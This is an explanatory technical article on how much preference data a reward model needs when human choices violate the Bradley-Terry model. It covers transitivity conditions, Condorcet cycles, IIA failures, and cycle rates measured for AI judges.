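# How much preference data a reward model needs when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

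## How comparisons become a reward, and what sample complexity means

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for a better response. Developers of large language models fit reward models to human judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn these picks into scores, developers need a choice model, a rule giving the probability that a person prefers one response to another. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. If people's choices follow this model, more comparisons bring the reward model closer and closer to the truth, at rates that theory can predict. Otherwise, more data reduces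 only part of the error, and whether more comparisons are worth buying depends on the size of that part and of the part that remains.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry objective as the most common one for reward models. Preference rewards now matter most where no program can check an answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon. Its reinforcement learning starts with checkable rewards for reasoning and code, and uses the preference reward only in the last stage, for open-ended quality. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without a reward model, on prompts whose answers a program could always check.

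### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on the subject, gives a typical comparison. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters shorter wavelengths more; the other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. In its basic form, the dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not a grade for either response or how close the decision was.

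The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a hidden score r and sets

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. An equivalent statement uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a preference probability p: the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 equal r₁ − r₂. Take three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0. People prefer the first to the second with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and the second to the third with the same probability. They prefer the first to the third with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Adding 10 to all three scores changes none of this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey that traces the formula back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, note that analysts therefore fix the scores by convention, for instance by making them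 sum to zero.

One derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula starts with a noisy judge. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, assume that the judge perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, interpret the errors as the biases of different annotators, so the formula gives the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the pool prefers one response to the other. Normally distributed errors lead to the closely related Thurstone model.

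In a reward model a neural network supplies the scores. The usual design takes a language model and adds a final layer with a single output. Training minimises the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Minimising the average loss over a dataset is maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry model. It is also ordinary logistic regression with score differences as the predictor, so much of classical statistics applies.

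### From scores to a policy

A policy, in this literature, is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits the reward model first and then adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the language model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could shift toward responses unlike any that annotators had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

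If the policy can take any form, the maximisation has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Raising a response's score by 1 therefore multiplies its odds against any other response by exp(1/β). This factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so small errors in the scores can become large errors in the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the same equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It replaces the score in the logistic loss with β log(π/π_ref) and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The loss still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for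 Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as logistic prediction of which response wins each comparison. They also warn that accuracy on comparisons does not by itself mean better answers, because DPO can raise the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's while both probabilities fall.

### What "enough data" means

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that is enough to bring an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky sample. The definition is incomplete until the error is specified, and papers on reward models use at least four kinds of error.

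A developer may want to predict preference probabilities, meaning how often people would pick one response over another. The logistic loss on fresh comparisons measures success at this. A weaker aim is to order the responses correctly, which only requires the model to score the more popular response in each pair higher. A more demanding aim is to recover the scores, up to the arbitrary constant, including the gaps between responses that no annotator has compared directly. A developer who cares only about the finished language model wants a good policy. The usual measure of this is regret, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy obtained.

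A reward model can easily meet one of these aims and miss another. Suppose the true scores of three responses are 2, 1 and 0, and the fitted scores are 5, 1 and 0. The order is correct, so a policy that always picks the top response makes no mistake. But the fitted probability that the first response beats the second is 0.98 instead of 0.73. An RLHF policy with β = 1 and a reference model that favours none of the three gives the top response 98% of the probability, where the true scores would give it 67%. Changing β can't correct all three probabilities, because it scales every gap between scores by the same factor, and the fitted gaps are 4 and 1 when they should be equal.

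Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to identify good ones. Correct ranking is enough for a system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not for RLHF with a penalty, where the solution also depends on how far apart the rewards are.

### The rates when the model is right

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the standard starting point. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the true reward is linear: a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. In a language model the features would be the activations just before the last layer. With n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weights then satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

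squared error ≤ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / n.

Ten times the data cuts the squared error to a tenth, and twice the features require about twice the data for the same error. The constant C grows exponentially with the range of the scores, because when every annotator picks the same option, the data show which score is higher but very little about the size of the gap.

The squared error in this bound is the squared mistake in the predicted score gap between two compared responses, averaged over only the pairs in the dataset. Suppose annotators compare formal responses with each other and casual responses with each other, but never a formal one with a casual one. If formality is one of the features, its weight has no effect on any comparison in the dataset, so more comparisons of the same kind will not help estimate it. The coverage condition therefore requires the compared pairs, taken together,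 to include differences in every feature that the policy will later depend on.

Zhu and colleagues constructed an example in which poor coverage causes failure even though the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reward is linear. There are four possible responses, and the policy that picks the one with the highest estimated score has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. In the same example, a more cautious policy, which marks down responses in proportion to how poorly the data cover them, has a regret that shrinks as 1/√n. The penalty for leaving the reference model also encourages caution, and Zhu and colleagues offer their result as a theoretical reason for it.

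Real reward models are deep networks and are not linear in any fixed set of features. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop linearity and ask only that the true reward be a smooth function of d inputs, with a number s for its degree of smoothness. They keep the assumption that the choice model is known, whether Bradley-Terry or a relative. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the squared error of the scores shrinks as

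n^(−s/(d + 2s)).

This is far slower than 1/n. With s = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. With hundreds of inputs, as in a language model's internal representation, more comparisons barely lower the bound. The bound covers the worst smooth function, and the functions that networks learn from real preferences are presumably easier, so the formula is more useful for identifying what helps (smoothness, few relevant dimensions) than for estimating how much data is needed.

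Their policy guarantee is looser still. In general it bounds regret by the cube root of the squared score error, but the bound improves towards the squared error itself when people clearly favour the best response on most prompts. Luo and colleagues also need a coverage condition, which requires the comparisons to link all possible responses into one well-connected network. Without it, a reward model can predict comparisons almost perfectly and still have the wrong scores.

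Sun and colleagues prove a companion result for the preference probabilities. Their network takes a fixed embedding (a list of numbers summarising prompt and response) as input, and its error in the probabilities goes to zero as comparisons accumulate, again more slowly when the embedding has more dimensions. They explain that the network is necessary because a typical preference dataset compares each response exactly once. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots also use the Bradley-Terry model, but one of them had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, over 26,000 for each. A typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N scores separately from random pairings takes on the order of N log N. A comparison on one prompt can carry information to another only because similar responses share features.

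### Excess loss, and error that data cannot remove

All these rates describe estimation error, the part of the error that comes from having finitely many comparisons. Identifying the rest requires a baseline, because even a perfect predictor has a positive logistic loss when people disagree. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, a predictor that predicts 73% has an average loss of 0.58 on that pair, and one that always predicts 50% has 0.69. Excess loss is the difference from the perfect predictor's loss, which is 0.11 for the predictor that always predicts 50%. It is zero only for a model that gives every compared pair its true probability.

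Excess loss also limits how far a model's accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it correctly predicts which response is preferred, can fall below the best achievable. Wills and colleagues use a standard inequality showing that this gap is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible. The inequality holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

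Changing one number in the three-response example makes the Bradley-Terry model wrong. People still prefer the first response to the second and the second to the third with probability 0.73, but they now prefer the first to the third with probability 0.73 as well, where the model requires 0.88. No three scores reproduce these probabilities. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the scores that minimise the loss predict about 0.66, 0.66 and 0.80, with an excess loss of about 0.011. More comparisons bring the fitted scores closer to these loss-minimising scores but can't remove that excess loss. A bigger network doesn't help either, because it still gives each response a single score. Wills and colleagues prove the general result that more capacity can remove the error from too small a class of reward functions, but not the error from a wrong choice model. In DPO the policy's log-ratios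 are the scores, so a reward class that is too small means a policy class too narrow to express the right ratios.

The remaining 0.011 is a misspecification floor, and how much it matters depends on which of the four aims one has. In this example, the probabilities will stay wrong however much data is collected, but the order is right because all three predictions fall on the correct side of one half.

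## What Bradley-Terry requires of preferences

No three scores could reproduce the preferences with 0.73 on every pair. The general rule behind that example is easiest to see in log-odds. Write ℓ(1,2) for the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2, so that ℓ(2,1) = −ℓ(1,2). The cycle sum of three responses to the same prompt is

ℓ(1,2) + ℓ(2,3) + ℓ(3,1).

If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when the cycle sum is zero for every three responses.

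If scores exist, the cycle sum is (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0. To prove the converse, Wills and colleagues pick any response as a reference, call it 0, and give each response i the score rᵢ = ℓ(i,0). The cycle sum of i, j and 0 is zero by assumption, so ℓ(i,j) = ℓ(i,0) − ℓ(j,0) = rᵢ − rⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

An older form of the condition avoids logarithms. The chance that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 in three separate comparisons must equal the chance of the same cycle in reverse. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this idea to a 1955 derivation by Good, who required the odds of 1 over 3 to equal the odds of 1 over 2 times the odds of 2 over 3.

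The requirement becomes more restrictive as the number of responses grows. Fang and colleagues point out that n responses have n(n−1)/2 preference probabilities, one for each pair, but only n−1 free scores. Three responses have three probabilities and two free scores, so the probabilities must satisfy one condition. Ten responses have 45 probabilities and nine free scores, which means 36 conditions. There are also 36 triples that include a given response, and the proof needs only those triples.

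Annotators rarely compare every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that with incomplete data the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs, whatever its length. For example, if annotators compare only 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 1, they never compare all three pairs in any triple, but the four log-odds must still sum to zero. If each response appears in only one comparison, the dataset has no loops, and some set of scores fits the compared pairs whatever the true probabilities are. A developer who wants to test the condition directly therefore has to collect comparisons that close a loop.

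### Two ways to fail

Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.70, response 2 to response 3 with probability 0.70, and response 1 to response 3 with probability 0.75. Every majority agrees with the ranking 1, 2, 3. But Bradley-Terry also requires the odds for the last pair to equal the product of the odds for the first two. Those are 7 to 3 each, so the last pair should have odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.845. The actual odds are only 3 to 1, and the cycle sum is log(49/27), about 0.60.

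Limited attention could produce such numbers. Xing models the log-odds in a comparison as the true score gap times an attention multiplier, which is lower when the relevant difference is harder to notice. If the multiplier is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores. Suppose instead that annotators register the full gap between neighbours in the order but only 65% of the gap between responses 1 and 3, perhaps because their formats differ so much that an error in one is easy to miss. The preference probabilities are then 0.70 for each neighbouring pair and 0.75 for responses 1 and 3.

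Preferences can also lack an order. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each with probability 2/3. Each log-odds is log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08. Such a cycle of majority preferences, called a Condorcet cycle, can arise even if nobody's own preferences are cyclic. Three equal groups of annotators with the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produce exactly these probabilities.

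Scores capture much more of the preference pattern in the ordered example than in the Condorcet cycle. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use a standard result that splits any complete table of log-odds into score differences and a cyclic remainder. With three responses, the remainder on each pair is a third of the cycle sum. In the ordered example, the log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.10. The score differences are 0.65, 0.65 and 1.30, and the remainder of 0.20 per pair accounts for less than 5% of the total sum of squares. In the Condorcet cycle, the score differences are all zero, so the remainder equals the full log-odds. Wills and colleagues measure the violation of Bradley-Terry across a population of prompts and responses by averaging the squared cycle sum over randomly drawn triples.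 The average is zero only if Bradley-Terry holds for essentially all pairs.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Psychologists and economists usually describe consistency with inequalities instead of an exact equation. Let p₁₂ be the probability of preferring 1 to 2, and suppose that p₁₂ and p₂₃ are both at least 1/2. Three forms of stochastic transitivity, each stronger than the last, then restrict p₁₃. The table compares them with two choice models, which determine p₁₃ exactly.

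| Condition or model | Requirement on p₁₃ | If p₁₂ = 0.60 and p₂₃ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 1/2 | at least 0.50 |
| Moderate transitivity | at least the smaller of p₁₂ and p₂₃ | at least 0.60 |
| Strong transitivity | at least the larger of p₁₂ and p₂₃ | at least 0.80 |
| Bradley-Terry | odds multiply | exactly 0.857 |
| Thurstone | gaps add on the normal curve | exactly 0.863 |

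*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses a stricter version of the moderate condition, under which p₁₃ must exceed the smaller probability unless all three are equal. Weak transitivity holds exactly when majority preferences form a ranking, possibly with ties. The Condorcet cycle violates it because p₁₃ is 1/3. The ordered example satisfies even the strong condition, because 0.75 is more than 0.70, but violates Bradley-Terry. A developer who checks only for transitivity will miss some violations of the model.

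Every score-based model satisfies the strong condition. In such a model p₁₂ = F(r₁ − r₂), where the link function F never decreases as the score gap grows. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function, and Thurstone uses the normal cumulative distribution function. If r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃, the gap r₁ − r₃ is at least as large as both r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₃, so p₁₃ is at least as large as both p₁₂ and p₂₃.

The noisy judge who adds a random error to each response's score belongs here only under certain conditions. Economists call this a random-utility model. If the errors are independent and all follow the same distribution, the difference between two errors has the same symmetric distribution for every pair. Its cumulative distribution function then serves as the link, and strong transitivity follows. Both conditions matter. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive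 Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate what happens with independent errors of different shapes by using Efron's dice:

- A has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B has a 3 on every face
- C has the faces 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D has the faces 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. Dependent errors can also produce a cycle, as the example of three annotator groups with rotated rankings shows. When an annotator is drawn at random from the pool, the errors on the three responses are linked because they all depend on the annotator's group.

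In a large class of models, some pairs are easier to compare than others, so preferences can violate strong transitivity but still satisfy moderate transitivity. Suppose response 2 is a copy of response 1 with a spelling mistake, and response 3 takes a different approach of about the same quality. People might prefer 1 to 2 with probability 0.95, 2 to 3 with probability 0.55 and 1 to 3 with probability 0.57. That violates the strong condition but not the moderate one. He and Natenzon (2023) study models in which the preference depends on the score gap divided by a distance between the two options, so a small gap between near-identical options can still produce a strong preference. Moderate transitivity holds because the distance from 1 to 3 is at most the sum of the other two distances, which makes the ratio for 1 and 3 at least the smaller of the other two ratios. He and Natenzon also prove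 that the stricter form of moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of these models. The class includes several standard models in economics, such as nested logit, where similar options share part of their error. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls strong transitivity very demanding and notes that most random choice models violate it, as do people in many experiments.

### Choices among three or more

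Some developers ask annotators to pick the best of several responses. The natural extension of Bradley-Terry gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. This requires a property that the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in 1959, now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio between the probabilities of choosing response 1 and response 2 must stay the same whatever else is on the list. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates Luce's theorem that, when all pairwise probabilities are positive, the property holds if and only if such scores exist. If the property holds, the choice probabilities from the full list can serve as the values of exp(r). On any shorter list, the ratios must stay the same and the probabilities must sum to one, so each response's probability must be its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over that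 list. With two responses, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

People violate this property whenever two options are near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot guessing a person's favourite pet, where half of people love dogs and half love cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" at 1/2 and split the cat lovers between "cat" and "feline", at 1/4 each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" then rises from 1 to 2, although nobody's preference between dogs and cats has changed.

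Bradley-Terry can fit pairwise comparisons perfectly and still give the wrong order when people choose among three responses. Xu and colleagues suppose that 60% of people want one kind of message, which responses 1 and 2 offer equally well, and 40% want the kind that response 3 offers. In pairs, 1 and 2 tie, and each beats 3 with probability 0.60. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 0 + log 1.5 − log 1.5 = 0, so Bradley-Terry fits perfectly and ranks response 3 last. More pairwise data would only make that ranking more certain. When people choose from all three at once, the 60% split evenly between responses 1 and 2, so the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Scores fitted to those choices rank response 3 first, by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

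Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated annotators who chose GPT-4's fuller answers over GPT-3.5's short ones about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs when each training query contained one answer from each system, but its accuracy fell below 50% when each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. Because the experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in practice. A zero cycle sum justifies scores for pairwise comparisons, but a developer who collects choices from longer lists needs the stronger assumption.

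### When the data guarantee it

All of these conditions start from how people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead, a collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes from a distribution p₋, with the two draws independent. Among records that contain responses 1 and 2, the odds that response 1 is the chosen one are

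p₊(1) p₋(2) / (p₊(2) p₋(1)).

The log-odds that the first response is preferred to the second are r₁ − r₂, where each response's score is r = log(p₊/p₋). The preferences in the dataset therefore satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly, whatever the distributions p₊ and p₋ are.

A developer can make preference data fit the Bradley-Terry model by having a strong language model write every chosen response and a weak one write every rejected response. But the score then measures which of the two models a response resembles. If 60% of the strong model's responses and 20% of the weak model's contain a bulleted list, and the responses are otherwise alike, a list raises the score by log 6, about 1.79, whether or not readers like lists.

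Conversely, if preferences satisfy Bradley-Terry, then some dataset with independently drawn chosen and rejected responses has the same preferences, but the actual dataset need not have arisen this way. One can construct such a dataset by taking any p₋ that covers all the responses and making p₊ proportional to p₋ × exp(r). In practice, an annotator usually sees two samples from the same model and picks one. A mediocre response is more likely to be chosen when the other response is poor, so the chosen and rejected responses are dependent even if the annotator follows Bradley-Terry perfectly. Evidence of dependence is therefore a reason to check the cycle sums, but does not by itself refute the model.

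Pukdee and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when the chosen response is produced by editing the rejected one, because the chosen response then depends directly on the rejected one. Suppose editors always fix the most obvious flaw. They shorten a long response, add an example to a short one, and add caveats to one with an example, which makes it long again. If these edits lead back to the original response, the dataset contains a cycle that independent draws could never produce. But if each draft appears only with its own edited version, there is no cycle, and scores can fit the data as closely as one likes. Pukdee and colleagues suggest standard statistical tests of independence for simple data but expect such tests to be difficult for text.

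### Four faults that look alike

A reward model can predict preferences badly, or reward the wrong things, for several reasons that call for different repairs.

Sometimes only the choice model's link function is wrong. The ordered example fits the scores 2, 1 and 0 exactly if a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.70 and a gap of 2 gives 0.75. The scores exist, but the logistic function converts them into the wrong probabilities. Switching to Thurstone's model, which would require 0.853 for a gap of 2 if a gap of 1 gives 0.70, would not help. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. A more flexible link would help, and Fang and colleagues cite recent work that leaves the link unspecified.

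In other cases the choice model is at fault because no consistent scores exist under any link, and repairing it requires more than one number per response. Condorcet cycles cause this, but orderly preferences can too. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it travels at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise tend to choose the more comfortable one. They prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, so the score gap between 1 and 2 must exceed the gap between 3 and 4. It follows that the gap between 1 and 3 must exceed the gap between 2 and 4. But buyers prefer 1 to 3 with probability 7/8 and 2 to 4 with certainty, which contradicts this for every link function. These preferences still satisfy strong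 transitivity. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any number of items from four up, some strongly transitive preferences are at least a fixed distance from every score-based model.

A reward class that is too small causes a different problem. People's preferences may satisfy Bradley-Terry even when the network can't represent the true scores. For example, a network whose scores depend only on length must give two responses of equal length the same score, even if they differ in accuracy. The true cycle sums are still zero, so adding capacity is enough to remove the error.

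Some labelling errors look like a wrong link function, and others are consistent with Bradley-Terry. If annotators press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, a true probability p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. For responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the higher-scoring response then wins with probability 0.685 in each adjacent pair. It wins with probability 0.805 in the outer pair, where Bradley-Terry would require 0.825 given the other two. The errors don't change the scores or their order, and a link function that allows for them fits the data. Systematic bias is harder to detect. Xing considers annotators who add a bonus to each response for some irrelevant quality, such as a familiar format. Their log-odds are still differences between scores, so every cycle sum is zero and a large enough network reaches zero excess loss. But the fitted score is the true score plus the bonus. If a correct response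 has a true score of 1, and a wrong but confident one has a true score of 0 and a bonus of 1.5, annotators prefer the wrong one with probability 0.62, and more comparisons from them will not correct this.

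## Evidence on whether preferences are transitive

A cycle in preference data may come from any of three kinds of judge. One person may prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. A pooled group of annotators may have the same cycle even though each member ranks the responses consistently, as in the example of three groups with rotated rankings. An AI judge, which is a language model that picks the better response in place of a person, may also have cyclic preferences. Evidence about one kind of judge is weak evidence about the others, and most recent measurements are of AI judges.

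### One person choosing repeatedly

The classic evidence that an individual's preferences can be intransitive comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used five gambles designed to lead people into a cycle. The first gamble paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, and its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Tversky wrote the payoffs as numbers but drew the probabilities as shaded parts of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the higher-paying gamble in each neighbouring pair. But the same person may choose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one, because the difference in probability between those two is easy to see, and that choice completes the cycle.

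Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitive choices, and had each of them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight violated weak transitivity in the predicted direction. Because of the screening, we can't use the experiment to estimate how common such people are. Iverson and Falmagne published a more suitable statistical test in 1985, and under that test most of the violations were small enough to be chance.

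Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a majority cycle in one person's choices doesn't prove that the person ever held a cyclic preference. Someone who picks one gamble over another on 14 of 20 occasions is not following a single fixed ranking without error. The person may have a transitive ranking on each occasion, but not always the same one. The choice frequencies then reflect a mixture of rankings, which can violate weak transitivity for the same reason that a group with rotated rankings can.

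They test a condition that every mixture of rankings must satisfy, the triangle inequality:

p₁₂ + p₂₃ − p₁₃ ≤ 1,

for any three options taken in any order. It follows from counting. Of the three statements "1 over 2", "2 over 3" and "3 over 1", a ranking can make at most two true. Averaged over any mixture of rankings, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, and writing p₃₁ as 1 − p₁₃ gives the inequality. The rotated rankings sit exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A cycle with probability 0.70 on each pair gives 1.10, which no mixture can produce. With up to five options, as in Tversky's experiment, the inequalities are also sufficient: any probabilities that satisfy all of them could have come from some mixture of rankings.

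Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that many of the supposedly intransitive results are consistent with transitive preferences. This doesn't prove that the preferences are transitive, because someone who follows a cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half chooses each option in a pair with probability 1/2, which satisfies every triangle inequality.

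This dispute matters less for a reward model than for psychology, because training uses only the choice probabilities. If a person's rankings rotate like those of the three groups, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every pair a probability of 1/2. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the excess loss is then about 0.057 whether or not the person was ever irrational, and more data won't reduce it.

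### People comparing model responses

Gambles with two attributes are very different from paragraphs of text, so more relevant evidence would come from people who judged all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, but there is little such evidence.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but its transitivity analysis covers AI judges, not the human labels. Most of those labels could not have revealed a cycle anyway. At least 95% of them come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange threads, in which one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and has a higher score. Because each comment has a single score, these preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences were intransitive.

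On Chatbot Arena, a smaller source for the same dataset, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. Each prompt normally yields only one pair of answers, which is too few to form a cycle. An analyst can pool the votes by chatbot and look for cycles among chatbots, but such a cycle could come from differences between prompts or between voters, even if each person's preferences are transitive.

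*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses artificial preference cycles. It creates them by switching criterion from pair to pair in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For example, response A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. The four resulting datasets have between 216 and 363 examples each. A person who changed criterion between comparisons would produce the same pattern, much as Tversky's students did, but these datasets don't show how often people do this.

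There is better evidence that pooled groups contain conflicting rankings, which a group cycle requires. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed votes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. Their fitted model divides the votes among three rankings of potential victims. The first accounts for 59% of comparisons and favours children and pregnant women. The second accounts for 26% and favours doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% follow a ranking unrelated to the first. Such disagreement can produce group cycles but does not have to.

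### How many cycles chance produces

Studies of AI judges usually report the share of triples on which the judge's choices form a cycle. Interpreting that share requires knowing how many cycles random variation alone would produce. Suppose a judge compares each of the three pairs in a triple once, and the three choices are independent. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The table applies this to preferences from earlier examples and to a three-way tie.

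| True p₁₂, p₂₃, p₁₃ | Does Bradley-Terry hold? | Chance that three single choices form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | yes | 13% |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 | no | 19% |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | yes | 25% |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | no | 33% |

Three tied responses satisfy Bradley-Terry but produce more cycles than the ordered preferences that violate it. In the last row, the true preferences form a Condorcet cycle, but the observed choices look like an ordinary ranking two times out of three.

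Under Bradley-Terry, independent choices among three responses form a cycle with a probability of at most 25%. The model makes a cycle and its reverse equally likely, so each has a probability equal to the square root of the product of p(1 − p) over the three pairs, where p is the probability of choosing one response in a pair over the other. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, that square root is at most 1/8 for each of the two cycles. A cycle rate above 25% over many such triples would refute the model. A lower rate is evidence for or against the model only if we also know how close the preferences were.

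How a developer assigns pairs to annotators also affects how cyclic the same population's preferences appear. A third of triples will be cyclic if different annotators, drawn independently from the rotated groups, judge the three pairs, but none will be if one annotator judges all three, because each annotator follows a single ranking.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, simulated larger sets of items. In one simulation, 30 items have Bradley-Terry scores spaced 0.3 apart, and a simulated judge compares each pair once. Their consistency measure is about 0.86, which corresponds to cycles in 3.9% of triples. Adding items at the same spacing lowers this percentage, because most triples then contain items so far apart that chance almost never reverses their order.

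Pokharel and colleagues also had three small language models compare homeless households by need and emergency patients by urgency. The cycle rate stayed roughly constant as they increased the number of cases, which they contrast with the falling rate in the simulation. But they varied the number by drawing random subsets of the same cases. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the whole set, so the expected rate stays constant for any judge, including one that follows Bradley-Terry.

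### AI judges

Asking a language model about all three pairs costs little, so cycle rates for AI judges are easy to find. Jahan and colleagues report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the questions from their human preference data. They queried each model three times and took the majority answer, using temperature zero, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so random sampling explains few of these cycles.

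Sensitivity to answer order might explain more. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, the accuracy of Llama and Gemini fell by about two percentage points, while GPT-4o's barely changed. In their illustration of a cycle test, the three comparisons present A before B, B before C, and C before A. A judge that always chose the first answer would then produce a cycle on every triple, even with no preference about content.

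Their percentages are also hard to compare with those of other studies. They call a triple untestable when B beats both A and C, since comparing A with C then cannot create a cycle. If the denominator excludes every triple that two comparisons settle, whether B wins both or loses both, a judge flipping coins would have a violation rate of 50%, compared with 25% over all triples.

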